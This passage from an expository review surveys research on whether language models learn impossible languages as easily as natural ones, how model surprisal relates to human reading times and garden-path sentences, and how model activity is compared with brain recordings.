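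It is hard to know which languages are impossible. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) notes that a pattern may be missing from the world's languages because of historical accident or because it would communicate badly. The paper reserves "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language, but nobody can observe those biases directly. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) adds that raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, and that adults in experiments already speak other languages, which affect how they learn. For most of the languages below, "impossible" is therefore an assumption, though a very safe one for languages with randomly shuffled words.

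### Making impossible languages out of English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made twelve impossible languages by applying rules to English text. The table shows what some of these rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2, the model they trained, splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf". Most of the rules move tokens rather than words, so the pieces of a word can end up separated.

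| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle, with one order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle, with one order for every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
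| Partial reversal, after a marker R | He cleans his R . lf he books messy very |
| Counting rule, with the verb's marker S four words late | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The remaining languages include a complete reversal and a rule that counts four tokens instead of four words. In the counting languages, the marker S replaces the ending of a singular verb, and P marks a plural one.

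Each family of languages has its own control. The shuffles are compared with ordinary English. The reversals are compared with English that has R inserted at the same random place but nothing reversed, and the counting rules with English that has the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." These last two controls include the inserted symbol because it can raise perplexity by itself, which would make a comparison with plain English unfair.

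One of these languages would be harder for any learner. Nine different tokens can stand in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. English grammar rules out nearly all of them, so anyone who knows which words are in a sentence can almost work out their order. A random shuffle makes every order equally likely, which adds up to

log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits

of surprisal to the sentence, or about 2 bits per token. Two extra bits per token multiply the perplexity by about four, and no amount of learning can bring it back down.

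The other rules in the table are reversible. Anyone who knew the rule could turn each sentence back into English, so an ideal learner would find the altered text as predictable overall as the original. If a real model does worse on the altered text, the difference comes from how that model learns.

### A network that learned unnatural agreement

Chomsky and colleagues based their claim on an earlier and smaller experiment. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and on three altered versions of the same text. In the first, they put a marker at a random point in each sentence and reversed everything after it. In the second, they inserted 23 copies of a random word after the marker. In the third, they replaced every word after the marker with a different one, using a fixed list of substitutions.

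They then tested whether a network scored the singular or the plural form of a verb higher when the marker came between the subject and the verb. In the repetition test, the repeated word was the wrong form of that verb. The network had to score "barks" higher than "bark" even after "The dog", the marker and 23 copies of "bark".

Accuracy was 79.3% in ordinary English, 79.3% with reversal, 75.6% with substituted words and 73.2% with repetition, where guessing would give 50%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the averages came from only a handful of training runs. The standard error for the repetition language was 4.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. It also tested only one point of grammar, and a network might choose the right verb form and still be much worse at predicting the rest of the sentence.

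Mitchell and Bowers also examined how the networks' weights stored this knowledge. A network handled singular and plural well in individual sentences but had no single concept of number across them. The weights it used for natural and unnatural structures overlapped substantially. The researchers took both findings as signs that the network had not learned agreement as people do.

### Twelve impossible languages and GPT-2

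Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer, from scratch on each of their languages, using transformed versions of the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They trained five models per language with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. Training lasted 3,000 updates, or ten to twelve passes through the text. To measure how well each model predicted its language as a whole, they computed its perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences altered by the same rule as its training text.

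Clear differences appeared after about 500 updates. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the window was smaller. The three-token shuffle and the "every other token" language came closest to English. The reversed languages were much closer to their control than most of the shuffles were to English, and Kallini and colleagues describe the differences among the counting languages as "quite minimal". In every family the control was the easiest to learn, though they report the perplexities as curves rather than exact figures.

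The ranking stayed the same under different schedules for raising the learning rate at the start of training. The main findings also held in a version of GPT-2 without positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position in a transformer's input.

GPT-2 did not learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, contrary to what Chomsky and colleagues had said about such models. But it learned several of the impossible ones nearly as well as English, including a partially reversed language modelled on the one from 2020.

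### Putting the verb's marker four words late

Perplexity averages over every token, so it could hide a model's difficulty in predicting a marker that appears only once in a sentence. Kallini and colleagues therefore ran two surprisal tests on the counting languages. The first measured the surprisal of the marker in its correct place, and the second measured how much higher the surprisal would be if the marker were missing and the next word came in its place. Suppose that after "He clean" the control model gives S a probability of 1/2 and "his" a probability of 1/64. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 6 bits, so the difference is 5 bits. A larger difference means that the model gives the marker a higher probability relative to the next word.

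The control did best on both tests throughout training. The models trained on the counting languages also learned where to expect the marker, but less reliably. They did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words. People probably don't share this bias, since tokens are the model's basic units and people are unlikely to process language in the same fragments.

The researchers then used a causal intervention to trace how the models chose between S and P. They gave a model the start of a sentence in two versions, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. They copied the internal activity at one position and layer from the plural version into the singular one, and checked whether the model now favoured P. Up to about the third of GPT-2's twelve layers, it did when they copied the activity at the subject's position. In later layers, it did when they copied the activity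 at the last token before the marker.

All three models, the control and the two counting ones, therefore carried the subject's number along a similar route. The control reached nearly 100% accuracy on this test earlier, after about 1,500 updates. Kallini and colleagues conclude that models develop "natural, modular solutions" even to unnatural rules. But the intervention changed only the subject's number, so it shows how the models decide which marker to use but not how they know when four words have passed.

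The comparison also fails to separate counting from distance, as Hunter (2025) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. In the control, the marker comes directly after the verb, but in the counting languages it comes several words later. A model might find any marker far from its verb hard to predict, whatever rule determines its position.

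A better control would put the marker at a distance but place it by constituency, the grouping of words into phrases. For example, a rule might put the marker after the verb's object. In "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", this gives the same result as counting four words. The two rules give different results for a sentence with a shorter object:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Marker after the object | He clean his bookshelf S every Sunday |
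| Marker after four words | He clean his bookshelf every Sunday S |

Human languages have many long-distance relations of the first kind, so a learner with a human-like bias should find that rule easier. Kallini and Potts accept that constituency matters here and suggest looking for models that show this asymmetry. Hunter's objection shows only that the original experiment could not have detected the asymmetry, so GPT-2 may still have it.

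### Nine languages and no consistent preference

The 2024 experiment also used only English. Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways: shuffling all the tokens in a sentence by a fixed rule for each sentence length, swapping neighbouring tokens, reversing the whole sentence, reversing part of it, exchanging the first and third tokens, and moving a marker from directly after the verb to three tokens later.

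They trained GPT-2 on every version and recorded its perplexity every 100 updates. For each of the 54 pairs, they calculated the average gap between the two curves:

mean error = (1/N) × Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the perplexity on the real language at the *i*-th measurement, Mᵢ is the perplexity on the altered one, and N is the number of measurements. A negative result means the real language was easier for the model.

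The result was negative in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). In most of them, the two curves almost coincided. Swapping neighbours made the language harder in eight of nine cases, but complete reversal and exchanging two tokens each did so in only two of nine. GPT-2 found completely reversed English and Italian easier than the originals.

Ziv and colleagues also asked whether GPT-2 separated the nine real languages, as a group, from all the altered ones. If it did, the real languages should have similar scores and the altered ones clearly worse scores. Scores should then vary more between the real and altered versions of one language than across languages altered by the same rule. Instead, they varied more across languages. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions were harder for GPT-2 than any version of the other seven languages.

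This is good evidence that GPT-2's perplexity cannot separate possible languages from impossible ones, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no bias, because large differences between languages can hide a consistent bias. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 50 on Danish and 55 on shuffled Danish, and 100 on Russian and 110 on shuffled Russian. Its perplexity is 10% higher on both shuffled languages, but it varies far more between Danish and Russian than between either language and its shuffled version. The 54 paired comparisons test for bias more directly.

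### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. The six rules used in 2025 don't include the random shuffle, which was hardest for GPT-2 in 2024, and swapping two tokens leaves most of a sentence intact. Counting how many comparisons go each way also gives tiny and large differences the same weight.

The studies also used different tokenisers. Kallini and colleagues used GPT-2's own, so their shuffles could scatter the pieces of "bookshelf" across a sentence. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces, which kept words whole. They don't expect this difference to affect comparisons within a language, but it may well, because a model that has to reassemble words as well as reorder them has a harder task for reasons unrelated to grammar.

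The training text was Wikipedia in one study and largely conversation, stories and subtitles in the other. The 2025 models also trained without a warm-up, the gradual rise in learning rate used for the 2024 models. The newer study's counting test used the same marker for every verb, so the model had to predict only the marker's position, not whether it was singular or plural. Neither study varied the corpus or the tokeniser alone, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

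Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the result. They argue that a measure of human-like bias should not be so easily reversed, which seems right. If the preference for real languages depends on the tokeniser, it is at least partly a preference for certain sequences of tokens.

A third study falls between the two. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang, Tatsuya Aoyama and colleagues, tested real, unattested and impossible languages from several language families, using a pretrained tokeniser for each language. The paper concludes that language models have some human-like learning biases, "though not full alignment". GPT-2 generally learned the real languages better, but there were exceptions. For example, an impossible version of Italian had a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian.

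### Whether probability tracks grammar

All these experiments infer what a model has learned from the probabilities it gives to text. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, question that inference. They took eight models that had already learned English and measured the surprisal of 50 ordinary sentences and four variants of each:

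| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water |
| Less frequent | John was craving a glass of cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold |
| Pragmatically odd | John was craving a glass of cold tears |
| Semantically odd | John was craving a glass of cold laptops |

Low probability was not a reliable sign of bad grammar. Ungrammatical sentences had higher surprisal than ordinary ones in all eight models, but semantically odd sentences had the largest increase in every model. In seven models, the increase for ungrammatical sentences was not reliably different from the increase for pragmatically odd ones, and in the eighth, the pragmatically odd sentences had the larger increase.

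An observer who sees only a high surprisal cannot tell whether the grammar or the meaning caused it. Chomsky's sentence about colorless green ideas, which is grammatical but meaningless, is a similar case. This is less of a problem for tests like BLiMP, because a good minimal pair keeps meaning and vocabulary nearly constant. "Cold water" and "water cold" meet that requirement, and the models distinguished them. The difference in size between that effect and the effect of "laptops" is harder to interpret, because one change reorders two words and the other introduces a new one.

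The experiment also differs from the studies of impossible languages, which trained GPT-2 on each altered language from the start. It tests whether a model trained on English detects a violation of English grammar. A person can find "water cold" wrong in English and still learn French, where adjectives often follow nouns.

Leivada and colleagues do not fully side with Chomsky either. The models they tested consistently assigned low probability to ill-formed sentences, so they reject the claim that such models are wholly incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible. But they doubt whether the models represent a violation of syntax as different in kind from a well-formed sentence about an absurd drink.

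### How much a model's success proves

In a 2025 commentary, Bowers and Mitchell argue that experiments since 2020 have strengthened Chomsky's case. They say that Kallini and colleagues found only two kinds of impossible language harder to learn than English, the random and the fixed shuffles, and several others that were almost as easy. The random shuffle has no order to learn. The fixed shuffle has a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. On this view, these languages are hard because they are random or complicated, and a model's failure to learn them doesn't show whether it has a human-like bias.

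Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the results, since every impossible language was harder for the models to learn than its control. That is correct, though many of the differences were small, as Bowers and Mitchell say. The results therefore contradict Chomsky's claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, but they don't show a bias strong enough to explain why human languages avoid counting rules.

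Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They infer that models were bound to fail on some impossible languages, so those failures prove nothing, while success on others falsifies models as accounts of human learning. The first inference goes too far, because the theorems don't show which kinds of data a given learner will find hard. It would still be informative if the languages that models find hard were reliably the ones people find hard, though the nine-language study suggests that they aren't.

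The second half assumes that people cannot learn these languages. Futrell and Mahowald dispute this, citing a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which, they say, people learned impossible Italian about as accurately as real Italian and at a similar rate.

Mitchell and Bowers had described the same experiment in 2020. Native German speakers learned modified versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real grammar with invented rules. One invented rule formed a question by reversing the whole statement, and another put the negative marker after the third word. The learners mastered both the natural and unnatural rules but responded faster to the natural ones. Learning the natural rules was associated with greater activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, while better performance on the unnatural rules was associated with less activity there.

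The two accounts agree about accuracy. Their claims about speed are compatible, because how quickly people learn a rule is a different measure from how quickly they respond once they know it. But Futrell and Mahowald leave out the reaction times and the brain imaging, which are the main evidence that people treat the two kinds of rule differently. The experiment supports their narrower claim that adults can learn a counting rule, but it also supports their opponents' view that people learn such rules with other mental resources, perhaps as they would solve a puzzle.

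In an older study that Mitchell and Bowers also summarise, Smith and colleagues (1993) taught an invented language, Epun, to a man named Christopher, who had an exceptional talent for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone learned the natural rules. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing the subject and verb, an unnatural rule that still depends on sentence structure. Nobody mastered a counting rule that marked emphasis on the third word, although adults in the other study learned a similar rule.

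Neither study tested small children, and Chomsky's claim is mainly about what children can acquire as a native language. The evidence about humans is therefore less certain than either side's argument requires. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model can be useful without sharing every human limit, and that its successes and failures can still show which biases help with language.

### What information locality explains

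Kallini and colleagues suggest that the bias GPT-2 shares with human language is towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. For example, "very" helps predict "messy" and usually comes just before it. In people, the bias probably comes from memory, because by the time a listener reaches the second of two distant words, the first has partly faded and helps less in predicting it. The researchers attribute the bias in models to training on next-token prediction.

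This explains much of the ranking. Shuffling tokens within windows of three leaves neighbouring English tokens at most five places apart, while windows of ten can leave them 19 apart. GPT-2 learned the language with the smaller window more easily. Moving one verb marker a few words along keeps all the other words in order, so it should raise overall perplexity only a little, as it did.

Reversing a text completely doesn't change the distances between its words. Each word in "messy very his" has the same neighbours as in "his very messy", and phrases remain inside phrases, though a pronoun may now come before the name it refers to. A learner whose only bias is for locality should therefore find reversed text about as easy as normal text. This fits the mixed results in the nine-language study. It also fits a 2024 finding by Luo, Ramscar and Love, cited by Bowers and Mitchell, that models performed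 equally well on forward and backward scientific text. People read and hear language in one direction, and would presumably find the backward version much harder.

Complete reversal and the exchange of two tokens have little effect on locality. The other four rules made the language harder in 24 of the 36 comparisons by Ziv and colleagues. This suggests that disrupting locality may make a language harder, but choosing which rules to leave out after seeing the results is not a fair test.

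Locality doesn't explain everything. Moving every other token to the front of the sentence puts "He" and "cleans", which were neighbours, five places apart, yet this was among the easiest of the shuffled languages for models to learn. The rule is simple, is the same for every sentence, and brings together tokens that were two places apart, which may compensate. Locality is also the same whether a marker is placed by counting or after a phrase, if the distance is the same, and many linguists care most about the difference between those two rules.

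Leivada and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that human locality comes from limited memory, while a model can still access the start of a sentence when it reaches the end. A model may therefore be able to learn a language that is impossible for people because it overloads their memory. Kallini and Potts propose testing this by weakening the models' near-perfect memory and seeing whether they then prefer more human-like languages. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the memory penalty they applied to a small GPT-2, and the results were mixed.

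### Word order without examples

Another way to look for a shared bias is to remove the evidence for a rule and see what the learner does. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to stand nearest the noun, then numbers, then words like "these". Both "these two fluffy dogs" and its mirror image, "dogs fluffy two these", fit this pattern. In one survey, 472 of 576 languages followed it.

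In experiments that Culbertson and Adger began in 2014, people learned phrases from an invented language. Each phrase had only one modifier, as in the equivalent of "dogs two" or "dogs fluffy". When people had to combine two modifiers, they reliably kept the adjective closer to the noun, although nothing in the phrases they had learned favoured that order. Later studies found the same preference in speakers whose native language goes against it.

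In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) adapted this experiment for models. In 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, they replaced every noun phrase that combined modifiers (numbers, adjectives or words like "this") with versions that kept only one. "These two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another. They trained transformers of three sizes on this text, with five runs per size, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the normal and swapped orders in 150 pairs.

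The models favoured the human-like order in 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of the pairs, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. They could not have memorised the order, since they had never seen the modifiers together.

One proposed explanation for the human preference is that adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns. The researchers measured these ties with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. As proposed, it was highest for adjectives and lowest for words like "this". But it correctly predicted a model's choice in each pair only 52% to 54% of the time, so word association doesn't explain what the models did.

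The training text may still have contained a clue, because the filter did not count "the" as a modifier and so left in phrases like "the two dogs". A model could have learned from these phrases that "the" comes first and treated "these" the same way. That would be a sensible generalisation from English rather than a bias the model had before training. But it can't be the whole explanation, because phrases like "the fluffy dogs" should have taught the models just as firmly to put "these" before an adjective.

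The models did not learn that order as firmly. Their preference was strongest for "these two dogs", at 94% in the two smaller models and 80% in the largest, and weakest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". People typically show the reverse, preferring the order most strongly when "these" is combined with an adjective. The models and the human learners favoured the same overall order, but probably for partly different reasons.

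## Reading: word prediction, eye movements and brain activity

People predict upcoming words when they read, and language models are pretrained almost entirely to do the same. Researchers can therefore compare the two word by word on the same text. They have asked people to guess the next word, tracked their eye movements and recorded their brain activity.

### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people and models the same task. Sixty players, who were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, worked through random passages from a collection of web pages. At each step they guessed the single most likely next token, and a website then showed them the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses in all.

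The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, then one of the largest models, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, also beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

The interface may have put people at a disadvantage. They had to guess tokens rather than words, and few knew how GPT-2's tokeniser splits text. The website accepted only valid tokens, and the researchers ignored the 6.3% of cases where players could not enter the answer, such as a line break. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the data, the gap shrank considerably. That may be because word fragments confused people, but the filter also removes many rare names, which models are better at predicting. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier study of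 a podcast transcript, in which a group of 50 people guessed 28% of next words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36%.

A single best guess ignores the rest of a predictor's probabilities, so a second game estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 players saw a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. Their answers give ratios between probabilities, and the researchers worked back from these to the probability of the correct token:

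P(correct) = 1 ÷ Σ [P(x) / P(correct)], summed over every token x

Suppose "mat", "floor" and "sofa" were the only tokens, "mat" was correct, and a player thought "floor" was half as likely as "mat" and "sofa" a quarter as likely. The ratios 1, 1/2 and 1/4 add up to 1.75, so the player's probability for "mat" is 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%. With a real vocabulary, the sum would require 50,000 answers per passage, so the researchers asked about a small sample of likely tokens and weighted the answers to estimate the full sum.

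People also did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure, but this result is less certain. Perplexity heavily penalises confident wrong answers, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the eleven options didn't let players express their predictions precisely. However, a small sample of tokens favours people, because it makes the perplexity estimate too low for anyone whose predictions differ a lot from GPT-2's. The first game is better evidence because it needs fewer assumptions.

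People write more coherently than GPT-2 but predict text less well. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Web text also contains more names and facts than anyone could remember. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning many regularities that people have little use for.

### How surprisal predicts reading time

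Typing a guess is slow and deliberate, so psychologists usually study prediction through reading time. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer times the presses. An eye tracker records how long a reader's eyes rest on each word when the whole sentence is visible.

To find out how predictable a word is, researchers used to ask people to complete sentences such as "I purchased a ...". Far more people will say "banana" than "cassowary". But Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that it would take many millions of participants to measure which of two very unlikely words is more predictable. A language model immediately gives a probability for every word.

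Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so halving a word's probability always adds one bit of surprisal. Gruteke Klein and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, cite a study that reanalysed earlier data with language models and found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. That would mean a fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 slows readers as much as a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000.

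Long and rare words take longer to read in any context. Researchers therefore first predict reading times from features such as word length and frequency, then add a model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. In early studies, models that were better at predicting the next word also improved the reading-time predictions more. This made sense if readers were also good at predicting the next word.

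From about 2022, studies with more powerful models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends with models of different sizes at different stages of training. As the models' predictions improved, their fit to human reading first improved and then got worse. This happened both for self-paced reading of articles and stories and for eye tracking of newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler, whom they cite, found the best fit after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what large models train on.

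Another paper by the same pair, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...* (2023), looked for the words responsible. It reported that the models assigned proper names much lower surprisal than people's reading times would suggest, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models.

Oh and Linzen use the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a large model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, while a reader who doesn't know the fact gives it 1/1,024. The surprisals are 1 bit and 10 bits. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time, the model's surprisal would predict a 4-millisecond delay, but the reader would slow down by 40 milliseconds.

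### What models remember and readers forget

Oh and Linzen argue that models have become too good at predicting words to resemble human readers, mainly because of their memory. Models retain far more from training than people do from a lifetime of reading, including facts, idioms from many dialects, and famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence. A model can memorise some passages after only a few exposures.

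Models also have a near-perfect memory for the text in their input, even across thousands of words. When a passage repeats, they can give its words probabilities near one. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the text word for word.

Human memory also fails within a sentence. Readers struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and surprisal from language models underestimates how much they slow down there. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" interferes with their memory of "keys". Transformers make this kind of mistake much less often.

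Several experiments support the explanation by limiting models. Surprisal fits reading times better when a model sees only a few recent words or gives recent words more weight. Yang and colleagues used a similar memory penalty in training, but for learning grammar rather than matching readers. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict how experts read such texts, but too much made its predictions worse.

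Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts, where names, facts and repeated words occur together. A larger model also differs from a smaller one in many ways besides memory. Oh and Linzen propose asking readers which facts they know, then timing them as they read sentences about those facts. This would test the explanation much more directly.

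They also mention that training rewards models for putting probability on the exact next word, whereas people's predictions are more diffuse. Limiting a model's memory may not remove this difference. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still expects a city, and may find any plausible city fairly easy to read. Flattening a model's probabilities after training improves its fit to human data, which suggests that models' predictions are too concentrated to match people's, as well as based on too much knowledge.

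### A sentence that sends readers back

If prediction explained all of reading, surprisal should also explain the trouble people have with a garden-path sentence, one whose beginning suggests the wrong structure. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tested this with sentences such as:

"The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial."

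Most readers first take "sent" as the main verb and think the suspect sent a file to somebody. But when they reach "deserves", it has no subject. The sentence makes sense only if "sent the file" describes the suspect, as it clearly does in the control sentence, which begins "The suspect who was sent the file deserves".

According to surprisal theory, readers keep both structures in mind and assign each a probability, and the difficulty comes from updating those probabilities. Suppose a reader gives the correct structure a probability of 1/32 just before "deserves". Since the word fits only that structure, it has 5 bits more surprisal than in the control sentence. At 3 milliseconds per bit, the reader would slow down by 15 milliseconds. Under the rival theory, the reader must also take apart the first structure and build another, which takes extra time no matter how improbable the word was.

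The researchers tracked the eye movements of 368 native English speakers as they read several kinds of difficult sentences, control sentences for comparison, and 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction. They obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models that varied in design, size and amount of training. For each set, they used only the ordinary sentences to estimate how much readers slow down per bit of surprisal. They then applied that rate to the difficult sentences and compared the predicted slowdown with the measured one.

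They also distinguished between readers moving on to the next word and looking back, which earlier key-press studies could not do. The table shows how much harder garden-path sentences are than their controls, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence. The model figures for forward reading come from GPT-2, which was closest to people. Each of the other model figures is the largest effect that any of the main models predicted.

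| Measure | Word | Readers | Predicted from surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | "deserves" | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers look back | "deserves" | 92% | 8% |
| | next word | 102% | 21% |
| Time on the word and rereading, when they look back | "deserves" | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| | next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounts for most of the slowdown when readers keep reading forward, but almost none of the rereading. However, in "suspect sent the file" sentences, readers who kept reading forward spent an extra 33 milliseconds on the word after "deserves", three times what GPT-2's surprisal predicted.

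No realistic surprisal could make up the difference. The highest rate the researchers considered plausible for rereading was 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the highest surprisal that the model with the steepest rate gave to any test word was 25 bits. Even a difference of 25 bits between the two versions would predict only

25 × 12.4 = 310 ms

of extra time at the next word, where readers took 584.

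Relating surprisal to reading time with a curve instead of a straight line would not help either. Timkey and colleagues compared garden-path words with words in ordinary sentences that had the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back, they spent an average of 1,840 milliseconds in the garden-path sentences and 802 milliseconds in the ordinary ones. Any formula based only on surprisal would give about the same reading time for both groups.

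The study, which Oh and Linzen co-authored, also counts against part of their earlier explanation. They had suggested that garden-path sentences are easy for models because models can keep several possible structures in memory at once. But two models that forget earlier words predicted rereading no better. Nor did models trained on explicit grammatical trees, even when they could keep only one structure at a time. Larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects, as they had in ordinary reading.

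Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction and repair are separate sources of difficulty, and that repair happens only on some readings. This seems the best explanation of the numbers. But they sorted the readings by what the eyes did afterwards, and some people who kept going may never have noticed the problem. If so, the good fit for those forward readings is little evidence of how they resolved it. Surprisal is a single number taken from a model's output, so these results don't show whether anything like repair happens inside the model when it reads "deserves".

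### How researchers compare a model with a brain

Researchers also compare language models with recordings of brain activity. In the most common method, people and a model receive the same text. The model's internal activity for each word is a long list of numbers, and researchers find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the signal at one place in the brain. They then apply the same weights to new text and correlate the predicted signal with the recorded one. According to *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, a fixed list of numbers for each word can predict brain responses this way, but transformer activity, which depends on context, predicts them more precisely.

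A high correlation shows that the model's activity contains information related to the brain signal, but not which information. For example, a brain region may respond more strongly to long words, and the model's activity may also reflect word length. The model will then predict that region's response well even if the two have nothing else in common.

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) reviews studies in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well. In others, shuffling the words of a sentence only modestly lowered the correlation between the model and brain activity. In one analysis, the meanings of individual words and the rate at which words arrived accounted for most of the transformers' success in predicting brain activity.

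The usual test also runs in only one direction, from model to brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes a vision experiment by Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Canada that tested both directions. Models that recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in primate brains fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' internal features. Comparisons between one brain and another did not show this imbalance. A model may therefore contain much of what a brain region contains and a great deal more that the usual test would miss.

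### Layers and the timing of brain activity

Some evidence for convergence comes from timing. A language model processes each token in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain goes through similar stages over time.

According to Sigmalive's *Νέα μελέτη*, a Greek news report, nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute story with electrodes on the surface of their brains. The researchers used each layer of models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 to predict the brain signal at many moments, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it. Deeper layers matched later activity. In the part of the frontal lobe that includes Broca's area, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85.

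That figure describes how regularly the best match comes later in deeper layers. The models' predictions of the brain signal itself could be much weaker.

Goldstein said in a news release that brains and models "seem to converge on a similar step-by-step buildup toward understanding". HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) adds that the findings challenge the idea that understanding relies mainly on strict rules. The timing alone can't support that claim, because a program that applied grammar rules could also build up meaning in steps. A better argument is that the models' activity predicted the brain signal better than traditional units such as phonemes and syntactic structures did. But the models' activity may also contain information about word meaning that those units leave out, so it could predict the signal better even if the brain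 relies on rules.

Some evidence also suggests that parts of a model match parts of the brain. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which are components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, researchers scanned people listening to stories and found that different heads best predicted activity in different regions of the cortex. The match varied with a head's layer and how far back in the text it drew information from.

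However, the resemblance levels off during training. *Dans quelle mesure les modèles d'IA ressemblent-ils au cerveau ?*, a French news article, describes a study by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and Georgia Tech, who tested eight models at 34 points in training, over 300 billion tokens. The models' match with the brain's language network rose along with their knowledge of linguistic rules and stopped increasing fairly early, while the models went on improving at other tasks. The researchers also found that the link between better word prediction and closer resemblance to people faded once models surpassed human proficiency. This fits the reversal in the reading-time studies.

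### Who did what to whom

Word meaning alone might produce much of the match. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* altered sentences before giving them to a model. Changing the words that carry most of the meaning reduced the match with brain scans more than changing the word order or small words such as "the" did. The fitted weights also transferred poorly to sentences about new subjects.

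Fodor and colleagues designed their sentences to separate the words from the structure. For example, "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and its swapped version, "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", use the same words in different roles. They wrote 108 such sentences, in six groups of 18. Thirty people read each sentence up to four times while being scanned with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow.

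For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, rather than predicting the brain signal directly. The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, but most of these have few words in common, so even a method that ignores sentence structure can tell them apart. The main test therefore used the 918 pairs within groups.

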